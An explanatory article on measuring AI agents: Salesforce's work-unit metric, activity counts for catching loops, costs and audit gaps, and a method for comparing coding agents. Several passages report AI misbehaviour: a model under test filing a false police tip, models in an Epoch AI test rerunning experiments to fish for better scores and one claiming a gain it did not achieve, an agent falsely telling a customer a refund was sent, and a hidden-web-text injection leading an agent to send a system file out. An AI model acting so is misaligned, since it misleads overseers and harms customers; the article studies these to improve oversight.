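Salesforce tracks tokens alongside work units, and it defends the new metric mainly by pointing to the ratio between them. It expects customers to get more work units per token as its platform and their own setups improve, which would imply more work for less money. Patrick Stokes, the company's president and chief marketing officer, said on the February earnings call that Salesforce could use the ratio to tell customers when they were getting a lot of work done for their tokens, and to offer help to those who were using many tokens but getting little done.

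Salesforce would treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate, which is a better use of the number than a leaderboard. The ratio also exposes some waste that a token total alone would hide, and could draw attention to an agent that writes pages of text before each simple action.

How well it works for retries depends on how many tokens they use. Suppose every tool call counts, and the successful refund run uses 20,000 tokens and earns 3 units, or 1.5 units per 10,000 tokens.

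- If ordinary software repeats the failed call automatically, the ten retries use almost no tokens. The failed run earns 13 units for about 20,000 tokens, or 6.5 per 10,000, so it looks more than four times as efficient as the run that worked.
- If the model decides on each retry and processes 20,000 tokens of earlier text again each time, the failed run uses 220,000 tokens. Its ratio falls to about 0.6 per 10,000, and the waste is easy to see.

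Any retry that uses fewer than about 6,700 tokens improves the ratio, even though none of these retries gets the customer a refund.

The ratio also depends on the kind of work. Salesforce expects simple, repeatable tasks such as calling another program to need fewer and fewer tokens, while complex problems may need more. The customer with the excellent ratio may just have easier problems. Comparing one customer's ratio before and after a change would avoid much of this difficulty if the mix of tasks stayed the same.

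Madhav Thattai, who runs Salesforce's AI business, told Axios that he could use up tokens by "running endless loops with Claude Code that led to nothing". This is a fair criticism of token counts, but the same loops would also produce plenty of work units under the broad reading of the definition, because they would process prompts and invoke tools.

Salesforce has better evidence of value than its count of work units, and that evidence doesn't depend on the count. It reports that agents have saved its sales staff more than 50,000 hours and that its support agents handle 96% of cases autonomously. The hours saved are closer to an outcome, although Salesforce doesn't explain how it estimated them. The 96% resembles a containment rate, so it may also include customers who gave up.

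Salesforce told Axios that one of its customers, Singapore Airlines, uses the metric to track how long agents take to resolve customers' problems. Resolution time is sensible to track, but the metric's published definition doesn't include time, so the airline must be combining the units with other data.

Axios warns that work units could become another vanity metric, because Salesforce designed the formula, decides what counts as a unit and controls the benchmarks, with no outside audit. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on the February earnings call that "we're still trying to figure out exactly what these numbers mean". Constellation Research still considers the metric a great start for discussion, because it shifts attention from the tokens a company buys to what the company does with them.

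### From 771 million to 7.2 billion

The number of units Salesforce reports per quarter has risen more than ninefold since February, but part of the increase may come from a change in how the company counts them.

| Quarter ending | Work units | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 771 million | +57% |
| April 2026 | 1.6 billion | +111% |
| July 2026 | 4 billion (restated) | Unknown |
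| October 2026 | 7.2 billion | +80% |

Salesforce's figures are inconsistent even across the first two quarters. In February it reported 2.4 billion units to date. Adding the next quarter's 1.6 billion gives 4.0 billion, but Salesforce reports a running total of 3.8 billion, and the gap is too large to be due to rounding. Units from service agents rose 80%, from 129 million to 232 million, yet Salesforce reports 66% growth on the same page. It may have revised its older figures or moved some units between categories, but it doesn't mention doing either on the page.

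The 7.2 billion comes from Salesforce's results of December 2, 2026. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) compares it with a "recalibrated" 4 billion for the previous quarter, and EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) also describes the 4 billion as restated. The 80% rise should be a fair comparison if both quarters follow the new rule. The earlier increase from 1.6 billion to 4 billion combines real growth with an unknown effect from the restatement, so it is not a fair comparison.

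Neither article gives a reason for the restatement, but one possibility is an acquisition. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin during the quarter, and a company that adds a new business to its count may adjust the earlier period to match. A broader definition of a unit would have the same effect. EconoTimes describes the total as covering both agents and AI features, and Salesforce already counted search and file summaries in Slack, its workplace messaging app. A rising total could therefore mean that agents are doing more work or that more people are asking Slack to summarise documents.

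Salesforce also left Agentforce's separate revenue figure out of the same results, after publishing it in each of the previous four quarters. That figure had been rising. Faisal puts Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, at about $1.2 billion in the quarter to April and more than $1.5 billion in the quarter to July.

According to Faisal, the news site Semafor was the first to point out the missing figure, and noted that companies usually stop publishing a number when it no longer makes them look good. The omission doesn't prove Agentforce's revenue fell. Salesforce did publish other signs of demand, including a 180% rise in bookings for AI products over the year.

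Salesforce may also have had an innocent reason to stop giving a separate Agentforce revenue figure. It increasingly includes agents in the licences that customers already buy, which makes agent revenue harder to separate. In May 2026, Salesforce (2026) regrouped its revenue into two broad categories because Agentforce had become part of all its applications. But it kept giving the separate figure for two more quarters, so the regrouping alone can't explain why it stopped in December.

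With both annual recurring revenue and the number of work units, an outsider could roughly check what the units were worth. Annual recurring revenue of $1.2 billion is about $300 million a quarter, or 19 cents for each of the 1.6 billion units in the quarter to April. This is a crude estimate because the units also cover Slack features whose revenue is counted elsewhere. If revenue per unit had fallen sharply between quarters under the same counting rule, investors could have asked whether customers were getting more work for their money or Salesforce was counting work that nobody would pay for. They can't make this comparison for the quarter to October because they have only the number of units, 7.2 billion.

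## Use activity counts for faults, spending and audit

The token and tool-call counts that made poor leaderboards still help engineers keep agents running. A count well above or below what is normal for that kind of task can be a sign of trouble.

| Use | Count to watch | Compare it with | A high value may mean | A low value may mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops and retries | Calls per task, identical calls in a row | Good runs of the same kind of task | The agent is stuck | It gave up or skipped steps |
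| Failing tools | Calls and errors for each tool | The same tool in earlier weeks | The tool is broken | The agent can't reach the tool |
| Spending | Cost per run and per day | A budget and the provider's invoice | A runaway agent, or harder tasks | Runs cut short, or missing data |
| New model version | Calls, tokens and errors per task | The old version on similar tasks | More retries, or more checking | Less waste, or skipped checks |
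| Audit | Traces received | Runs started, and other systems' records | Duplicate runs | Lost or disabled logging |

### Loops and retries

An agent is in a loop when it keeps repeating actions without getting closer to finishing. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that called a web search tool with incorrect arguments, got an error, reasoned about it and made exactly the same call again. A count of identical calls in a row reveals such a loop sooner than the total number of calls does. The loop detector in the coding agent OpenHands reacts when the same action gives the same result at least four times, or an error at least three times. It also looks for two actions that alternate for six or more cycles.

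Some repetition is legitimate. An agent may check every minute whether another system has finished, and PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, advises raising the thresholds for such work. Detectors also miss some loops. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, warns that its detector doesn't catch loops in which the inputs change. An agent that rewords a failed search each time it retries never makes two identical calls, so a company also needs an alert on total calls per task.

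In a retry storm, many agents repeat calls to a service that is already failing. If 100 agents each make one call and retry it five times, the service gets 600 requests instead of 100, which can keep it from recovering. The best number to watch is attempts per task for each service, because error counts can understate the problem. According to *The New Claude Code Monitoring*, an unofficial guide, Claude Code logs an API error only after all its retries have failed. If every request succeeds on the last retry, the chart shows slow requests but no errors.

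Agents can also make each other retry. Zheng and colleagues monitored six coding agents working on the same project, and some retried many times because they were competing for locked files.

### One alert, from count to trace

Suppose a company checks 1,000 successful refund runs and finds that 98% used between 4 and 22 tool calls. It sets an alert for any run outside that range. A later run triggers the alert on its 23rd call. By the time an engineer opens the trace, the run has made 61 calls.

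The first three calls looked up the order, the customer and the refund policy. The other 58 all went to the refund system, and each returned the same error because a required field was missing. A rule that stopped the agent at the third identical error would have ended the run after 6 calls. If the model processed about 20,000 tokens for each call, the last 55 calls used about 1.1 million tokens. The engineer corrects the field and then searches for the same error in other runs, since other customers may also be waiting for refunds.

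The same alert flags a run with only two calls. In that run, the agent looked up the order and the policy, then told the customer the refund was on its way without calling the refund system. This run would look better on a cost chart than any of the good ones.

The range excludes 2% of good runs by design, so 500 good runs a day would produce about 10 false alarms. If only one or two runs a day are broken, engineers may soon stop reading the alerts. The company could widen the range, or send an urgent alert only after a second sign of trouble, such as repeated errors. It also needs a separate range for each kind of task, because a disputed payment might normally take 40 calls.

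### Tools that fail

Grafana Labs lets users sort tools by number of errors or by error rate, and the two rankings can differ. A search tool with 200 errors in 10,000 calls has an error rate of 2%, while a calendar tool with 8 errors in 10 calls has a rate of 80%. The search tool may affect more runs, but the calendar tool is more likely to be broken. Each tool's history also matters, because a search tool that fails 2% of the time every week is less urgent than one whose error rate has just risen from 0.1% to 2%.

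A tool may show no errors because the agent has stopped calling it, for example after someone accidentally removed it from the agent's settings. The chart should therefore show calls next to errors.

A slow tool isn't necessarily faulty either. A call that seems to take ten minutes may have spent nine of them waiting for a person to approve it. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains that traces from its agent software record this wait separately from the tool's execution.

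### Spending limits

A dashboard is a poor place to enforce a spending limit because its data arrive late and can be incomplete. Anthropic's software exports metrics every 60 seconds by default, and a process that is killed loses any data it hasn't sent. Records of failed or aborted requests may also lack token counts, so a run that includes them can look cheaper than it was. The program that runs the agent should check the limit before each model call, leaving the dashboard for review.

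A limit per run isn't enough on its own. Suppose a normal run costs $0.40 and the limit is $4. If a scheduling error starts 5,000 normal runs overnight, they cost $2,000 without any of them reaching the limit. A daily limit would catch this, and so would an alert for unusual jumps in daily spending, like the alert Shopify added to its dashboard.

Once a limit is in place, the company should also count the runs that the limit stops. Cutting off difficult tasks lowers the average cost, which can look like an improvement in efficiency. Grafana Labs warns that its cost estimates are not invoices, so somebody should compare the estimated total with the provider's bill each month.

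### A new model version

Engineers can notice the effect of a new model or prompt more easily if they label each run with its version. Grafana Labs has a view called "Sudden changes", which compares agents and tools with the previous time window, and another called "High levels", which checks absolute values. Both are useful because a comparison with the recent past can miss slow growth. If tokens per task rise by 5% a week, no single week looks alarming, but the figure more than doubles in 15 weeks.

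The comparison can mislead if the tasks changed at the same time as the version. A company can avoid this by running both versions for a week and assigning tasks to them at random. If the new version averages 7 calls per task instead of 12, the engineer should check which calls disappeared. Fewer repeated searches would be an improvement, but fewer test runs might mean that the agent has stopped checking its work. Grafana Labs' evaluation scores can help the engineer tell which has happened.

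### Reconstructing what an agent did

After a complaint, an investigator needs to know what the agent did, in what order and for whom. Anthropic's traces include a session identifier and show any sub-agent's steps beneath the call that started it. If one agent serves many customers, the company running it has to add each customer's identity to the records, because by default they identify only the account the service uses.

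The traces may still not contain enough detail. By default, Anthropic's software records tool names and durations but not the prompts, commands or files. A company can choose to record these too, but it then has to store whatever confidential material the agent handles. The records may also be spread across several logs. In the IBM system described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, each agent writes its own log, so an investigator has to combine them to follow one request.

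Counts help show whether the record is complete. If the scheduler started 500 runs and the monitoring software received 480 traces, 20 runs are missing. If the payment company lists 212 refunds and the traces contain 209 successful refund calls, somebody should find out who or what made the other three.

### Anthropic's study of oversight

Activity counts can also describe how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in Claude Code, from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

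The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may have come to trust the tool more or given it more ambitious tasks. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so a change in who was using the product may have affected the figure.

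People with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. That increase alone would suggest less oversight, but experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It concedes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The default setting, which asks for approval of each action, may also explain part of the difference in approvals.

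Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A dashboard that counted every stop as a failure would penalise these questions, although some may have been unnecessary.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high. The study covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic couldn't link the calls into whole sessions, see any human review that happened later, or tell real actions from tests.

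### Rare harmful acts

In that sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, and the percentage doesn't show how much harm any of them could do. The percentage can also fall even when the risk doesn't. If an agent reads 99 files and sends one email, 1% of its calls are irreversible. If it reads 199 files before sending the same email, the share is 0.5%.

In July 2026, a Claude model under test submitted a false tip about an unsolved case to a police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. If a company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day, one such submission would raise that day's total by 0.002%.

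Finding these acts requires looking at what the agent did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found only the four serious incidents the company already knew about. Software first selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them.

A company can use activity counts to catch dangerous actions if it counts those actions separately. It could keep one counter for payments, one for deletions and one for messages to outsiders, and send an alert the first time an agent takes one of these actions when its task doesn't call for it. This works well for tools with a single purpose but badly for a tool that runs any command the agent writes, because reading a file and deleting a database can both appear as "command executed".

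### What an agent logs and what it changes

AgentSight was an early attempt to connect an agent's instructions with their effects on the computer. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small monitoring programs inside the core of an operating system. It captures the text that passes between the agent and the model, and records which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make. It then links the text to the actions by checking whether the agent started the program, whether the action came within a fraction of a second of the model's response, and whether the same file name or command appears in both. A second model checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

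In one test, a coding agent building a project read hidden text on a web page that led it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model flagged the actions as not fitting the task. Monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues support their claims about detection with three case studies, which can't show how often the system misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

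AgentSight follows only the agent and the programs it starts. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can create a scheduled job that runs hours later, after the agent has stopped. The

system it describes labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens the file. In two case studies, the researchers used it to trace delayed actions back to the conversation that caused them. The system increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%. The researchers haven't yet measured how often it assigns a label wrongly or loses one.

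Wong and Chen (2026) are more cautious in *ExecWeave*. They keep what the agent reported separate from what the machine observed, and link a command to a program only if exactly one program fits. They argue that a false link can be worse than an "unknown", because it can blame one agent for another's act. Their method still made false links when it had no record of the right program. It also added to running time, with median increases of 62% to 409% across three tasks. At 409%, a one-minute job takes about five minutes.

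All three systems observe the computer that the agent runs on. A company still has to check its payment processor's records to find out whether a refund reached the customer.

### Counts on a shared screen

Austin's distinction between information and motivation implies that diagnostic counts should be kept out of rankings and rewards. Keeping them out is hard once the counts are on a shared screen. Dynatrace's dashboard for Claude Code shows API errors and tool success rates alongside commits, pull requests and lines of code. A manager who sees a team's error rate every morning can't easily forget it at review time, even if a written policy forbids using it.

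Investigators need labels that show who started each run, but these labels also make it easy to rank colleagues. Grafana lets users with the right permissions copy a chart to another dashboard, which may not include any warning about the chart's purpose. A company can show names only to the people who investigate incidents and let everyone else group the counts only by tool, task and version. This gives limited protection in a small team, because everybody already knows who runs which agent.

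If people think errors will count against them, they have a reason to hide the errors. A developer could make a failing tool return an empty result instead of an error. The error chart would improve, but customers still wouldn't get their refunds, and the engineer who relied on the chart would lose the warning. To catch this, someone can read a random sample of traces each month, including runs with no recorded errors, and compare the failures they find with the number on the dashboard.

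## Compare agents without paying for busywork

A company that keeps its diagnostic counts out of rankings still has to choose which agent to buy or keep. It should follow the eight steps below in order and write down its choices for the first five before either agent starts work, because people who have seen the results can usually find a rule that favours the agent they prefer.

### 1. Name the decision

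To test which agent is better, a company needs a question that specifies the options, the kind of work and the decision date, such as whether to replace Agent A with Agent B for bug fixes in the billing software when the contract ends in March. The company can then work out which tasks to test, how long it can wait for results and how large a difference would matter. If switching costs $20,000 and the company expects 1,000 successful fixes during the next contract, B has to save more than $20 per fix for the switch to save money.

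A test comparing two agents is a waste of money if the people choosing between them can't describe a result that would change their choice, because they have already decided.

### 2. Define the outcome and choose who judges it

For a coding agent, a reasonable outcome is that the defect no longer occurs and nobody had to revert or repair the change within 30 days. For a support agent, it could be that the refund arrived and the customer didn't have to ask again, whether or not the vendor counted the case as resolved.

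The definition also has to cover pull requests that are still open and those that closed because of duplication or inactivity. Copilot's acceptance rate is 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) and 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, which leaves out open pull requests. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) finds that 22.1% of agents' unmerged fixes closed because another pull request had solved the issue, and 9.2% because of inactivity. Counting these as failures penalizes the agent for how the project works, but leaving them out hides how often an agent duplicates other people's fixes. Either rule is defensible if the company picks it in advance and applies it to both agents.

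The judge should know the work well, gain nothing from the result and not know which agent did it. Experts can reject work that looks good on activity metrics. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test in which agents got six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents completed the engineering without help, so a dashboard that counted commits and experiments would have looked good. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have worked on the same question may score more harshly than other experts.

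To check whether the definition of success is clear enough, two people can judge the same 50 cases separately. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used this check on 50 pairs of pull requests. Two judges decided whether the second pull request in each pair fixed the first, and they agreed on 45 pairs. If a company's judges disagree much more often, they probably understand success differently.

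### 3. Assign comparable tasks at random

If staff choose which agent gets which task, one agent may get easier tasks, which would distort the comparison. Assigning tasks at random evens out differences in difficulty on average, including differences nobody has thought to measure.

The tasks used to compare agents should resemble the work the agents would do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could automate its staff's jobs by giving six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from their work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It concluded that the models couldn't yet do so (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Eleven tasks can show that an agent is nowhere near good enough, but they are too few to distinguish between two agents of similar quality.

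It helps to sort the tasks by type and project first, then assign them at random within each group. Agents' acceptance rates differ much more on some types of task than on others. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, every agent had an acceptance rate above 79% on documentation, but on bug fixes the rates ranged from 45.6% for Devin to 83.0% for Codex. Maintainers also differ in how readily they accept agents' work. Qi and colleagues found that the projects that had merged the smallest share of other agent pull requests accepted 33% of agents' performance fixes, while those that had merged the largest share accepted 84%.

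Comparing the months before and after a switch from one agent to the other is easier, but it can mislead. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so the agents probably weren't the cause. A company that replaced its agent during that period could have seen its merge rate rise for reasons unrelated to the new agent.

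Where people work with the agents, the company can randomly assign people to agents instead. In the pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Giving everyone the same task removes differences in difficulty, but the result applies only to that task.

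Random assignment fails when people can get round it. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explain that some developers in METR's second experiment refused to work without AI, and that a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who took part. In a company, the usual problem is a developer who quietly moves a difficult task to the agent they trust more. The company should still count that task under the agent it was originally assigned to, and treat frequent moves as a sign that the comparison is becoming unreliable.

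### 4. Count all the costs, including review

Conaway recommends combining DORA's delivery measures with the cost per accepted change and the rate at which developers rework code. Dividing the cost by surviving changes instead of accepted ones puts reverts into the same figure:

cost per surviving change = (agent's bill + review hours × hourly cost) / (merged changes − reverted changes)

Suppose a company tries two coding agents for a month, and an hour of review costs $100. Each pull request handles a different task, and the tasks are all about the same size.

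| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 100 | 240 |
| Merged | 60 | 96 |
| Reverted within 30 days | 6 | 24 |
| Surviving changes | 54 | 72 |
| Agent's bill | $900 | $2,400 |
| Review | 40 hours, $4,000 | 120 hours, $12,000 |
| Total cost | $4,900 | $14,400 |
| Cost per surviving change | $91 | $200 |

Agent B has more pull requests opened, merged and surviving than Agent A, but each of its surviving changes costs more than twice as much. B's average of $200 per surviving change understates the cost of the additional changes it produces. Choosing B over A costs an extra $9,500 and yields 18 more surviving changes, or about $528 for each additional one.

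Without the review hours, the same 18 changes would seem to cost only $83 each. But agent A is cheaper at any hourly rate. Even if review were free, a surviving change would cost $17 from A and $33 from B.

B can still be the right choice if the company needs more than 54 changes a month, A can't supply them, and each extra change is worth more than $528. A might be unable to supply them because its vendor caps usage or because the remaining tasks are too hard for it. If A could take on more tasks at the same cost and success rate, it could produce 18 more surviving changes with about 33 more pull requests, for about $1,630.

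If A has reached its limit and the company would otherwise pay a developer $800 for each of the 18 changes, B saves $4,900 a month. The saving is real only if reviewers can spare another 80 hours without creating a queue. The company could also keep A and give B only the tasks that A fails, but those would be harder than average, so B's cost of $200 per change would probably rise.

The table also leaves out the cost of the reverts. If each one takes a developer two hours, the cost per surviving change rises to $113 for A and $267 for B, and each of B's extra changes costs $728. A serious failure in production could cost far more. Costs like these, when a company leaves them out, usually appear in another team's budget, for example as overtime for reviewers in a month when the agent's bill went down.

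### 5. Wait long enough for reversals and repeat contacts

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests for 30 days and found that half of the follow-up fixes arrived in the first week. A company that counts fixes after only a week will therefore miss about half of those it would see in a month.

Thirty days is still short for some purposes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found in *Will It Survive?* that when developers modified a line from a merged pull request, they did so after a median of about 40 days. Many of those changes added features rather than repairing anything, so a longer wait captures more failures but also more ordinary development. For a refund, the wait should at least cover the customer's next bank statement.

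Each change needs to be tracked for the same length of time after it is merged. If Agent B merges half its work in the last week of the test, its revert rate on the final day will look too low. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues excluded every pull request they couldn't track for a full 30 days.

Someone should confirm what a later fix was for before counting it as a failure of the original change. Within 30 days, 22.9% of agents' merged pull requests had a later fix that touched one of the same files, but checks by people and a language model confirmed a fix for the original change in only 4.5%. Counting every later fix to the same file would have given about five times as many failures. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes, so a count of merged pull requests would often credit it for both the faulty change and the repair.

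The company can check whether the wait was long enough by looking at the same changes again after 60 or 90 days. If many more have failed, or the gap between the agents has changed, the next test needs a longer wait.

### 6. Audit a random sample by hand

An audit is a check of the finished work by someone who doesn't rely on the dashboard. The sample has to be random, because an agent's vendor will show its best cases, and complaints will lead to its worst. The usual approximate margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

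margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of cases that pass and n is the number of cases in the sample. The margin is largest when half the cases pass. With 50 cases, that largest margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/50), or about 14 percentage points either way. If 25 of the 50 pass, the true share could plausibly be from 36% to 64%.

| Cases audited | Largest margin, either way |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points |
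| 100 | 10 points |
| 200 | 7 points |
| 385 | 5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, but fewer are needed when the sample is a large share of the total. Rahman and colleagues needed 325 of 2,092 pull requests for a margin of 5 points when they audited who had really written agents' code. In the example, Agent A has only 54 surviving changes, so the company might as well audit them all.

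With 50 cases from each of two agents, the margin of error on the difference in their success rates can reach 20 percentage points. An audit this small can't reliably show which of two similar agents is better, but it can expose an exaggerated claim. If a vendor reports 95% success and only 35 of 50 cases pass, the true rate is very unlikely to be 95%.

The auditor should see the task and the result, but not the trace or the agent's name. For a bug fix, the auditor can reproduce the original fault, apply the change and check that the fault is gone. If the agent also wrote tests, the auditor can use the method in *SWE Atlas* (2026), which runs the tests on the working code, then replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing and runs them again. The tests should pass the first time and fail the second, since tests that pass both times would not have caught the broken code.

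Language models can reduce the work if people check the uncertain cases. Rahman and colleagues compared three models' classifications of why developers had changed code with human labels. The labels matched in 86% of cases where all three models agreed, but in only 54% where they split two to one. People should check the split cases first, along with some of the unanimous ones, since about one in seven of those was wrong.

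Auditors can become careless, especially when nearly everything passes. The company can check for this by adding a few changes it knows are faulty. If the auditors approve those, their other approvals aren't very reliable.

### 7. Keep one measure that nobody is rewarded on

Once the company chooses agents by cost per surviving change, vendors and developers have a reason to lower that cost in unhelpful ways, such as preferring small, safe changes. The company can detect this by also tracking a measure that nobody has a reason to influence.

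A second measure should come from a different source. If the company pays for surviving changes in its billing software, it could also track how many billing faults customers report. If the cost per surviving change falls for two quarters but customers report as many faults as before, the agent may be making changes that don't matter to customers. Growth in the number of customers could also explain the steady number of reports.

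The extra measure should lead only to an investigation, never to a bonus, a penalty or a contract renewal. The company needs to replace the measure once it appears in a performance review.

### 8. Repeat after the agent has changed

After changing the agent's model or prompt, or training it further, the company should repeat steps 3 to 6 with tasks that nobody used for tuning. If the agent improves on the old tasks but not on new ones, its developers have probably tuned it to the old tasks.

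A full comparison after every small update would cost too much. A modest sample of new tasks is enough to reveal a large drop, and the company can save the full comparison for a major new version or a contract renewal.

### Passing tests and mergeable work

Automated tests are fast and cheap to run, and an agent can't pass them by sounding persuasive, but they cover only part of what makes a change acceptable. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores bug fixes by running tests, and about nine in ten had passed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

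The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the best achievable result and scaled the agents' rates to match, so an agent with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After this adjustment, the automated scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some objections were about style, but others were that the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

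Unlike most human developers, the agents had only one attempt and got no feedback. METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of mergeable work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may well do better. But a company that chooses an agent on test results alone could pay for changes that its reviewers won't accept.

An agent's own tests are even weaker evidence. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B in which the agent passed a test it ran itself. In about half of them, the agent ran the file or module that held the benchmark's hidden tests. Even then, 28% of the changes failed the hidden tests.

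Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI says that tests from real pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change rather than every valid solution. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) scores changes against a list of requirements, and some changes that failed the tests scored higher than some that passed. A change can meet most requirements but fail the tests on one essential condition, or pass them while omitting something they don't check. When tests and a reviewer disagree, an auditor should look at the case before the company counts it as a success or a failure.

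### Survival and acceptance rates

Counting surviving changes can also mislead, because code survives when nobody touches it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files with agent code developers would later modify. A model that used only the file's size and recent changes scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 for a model that used the code itself and 0.5 for guessing. An agent that works in rarely edited parts of the software can therefore get a better survival rate than an equally good agent that works in frequently edited parts.

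One large change can also dominate the result. In the later study by Rahman and colleagues, a single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and developers modified only 4.8% of the lines in it. Developers appeared to modify Devin's lines at 0.90 times the rate of human-written lines when that pull request was included and 1.42 times when it was excluded, though neither figure is statistically reliable. A company can keep one large change from dominating by counting each change once, whatever its length.

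Survival also doesn't show why developers changed the code. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) found that developers modified agents' code about as often as human code across 182 projects, but that agents' code received 46% more corrective maintenance, such as bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar method to their own data and found that agents' code needed less corrective work when they classified changes by keyword and more when they used language models, but neither difference was statistically significant. It is still unclear whether agents' code generally needs more corrective work, but a company can find out for its own code by reading a sample of the later changes.

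Acceptance rates favour easy tasks, so the agent with the higher overall rate can be the wrong choice. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Devin was far behind Codex overall but slightly ahead on writing tests, which matters to a company that mainly needs tests. Reviewers may also accept claims without much evidence. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Davis (2026) compared 1,130 agent pull requests offered as performance improvements with 1,130 by humans. Of those that reported any validation, about half included no measured number.

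### Model graders and agents' own reports

A language model can grade thousands of results for less than the cost of one human audit, but some model graders can hardly tell good work from bad. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) develops agents alongside the model reviewers that judge them. In a test during development, only one of its code reviewers separated failing changes from passing ones. One reviewer's instructions included the rule "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass". *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer of research papers "cannot be trusted in isolation".

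A grader can have high accuracy and still be useless. If 90% of an agent's changes are good, a grader that approves everything is right 90% of the time. The company should therefore check separately how many good changes and how many bad ones the grader approves.

The agent's own account of its work needs the most care. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. After adjusting for how slow its method was, Sol achieved at most 15% of the gain of a recent method developed by humans. Fable 5 achieved no improvement but claimed one.

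Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a poor method look better. The best of 20 runs stands out partly by chance, as does the busiest of 20 agents. In their recorded reasoning, both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

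Epoch AI's test involved difficult research, and an agent may have less reason to exaggerate about a simple bug fix. A company can still guard against exaggeration by having someone else rerun the final result, on fresh data where possible. An activity count can help an auditor decide what to ask about, for example when the log contains 20 nearly identical runs and the report presents only one.

### When outcomes are slow, noisy or hard to attribute

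The main objection is practical. A contract may end in two weeks, while a faulty change may take months to cause trouble. There may be too few failures to compare, and several people may have contributed to each success. Pull request counts, by contrast, are available today and require no judgement.

When outcomes take a long time to appear, the company has reason to choose an option it can easily reverse. It can sign a short contract based on early evidence, such as reverts in the first week, and decide again after 60 days. It should use older work to check whether the early evidence predicts later failures.

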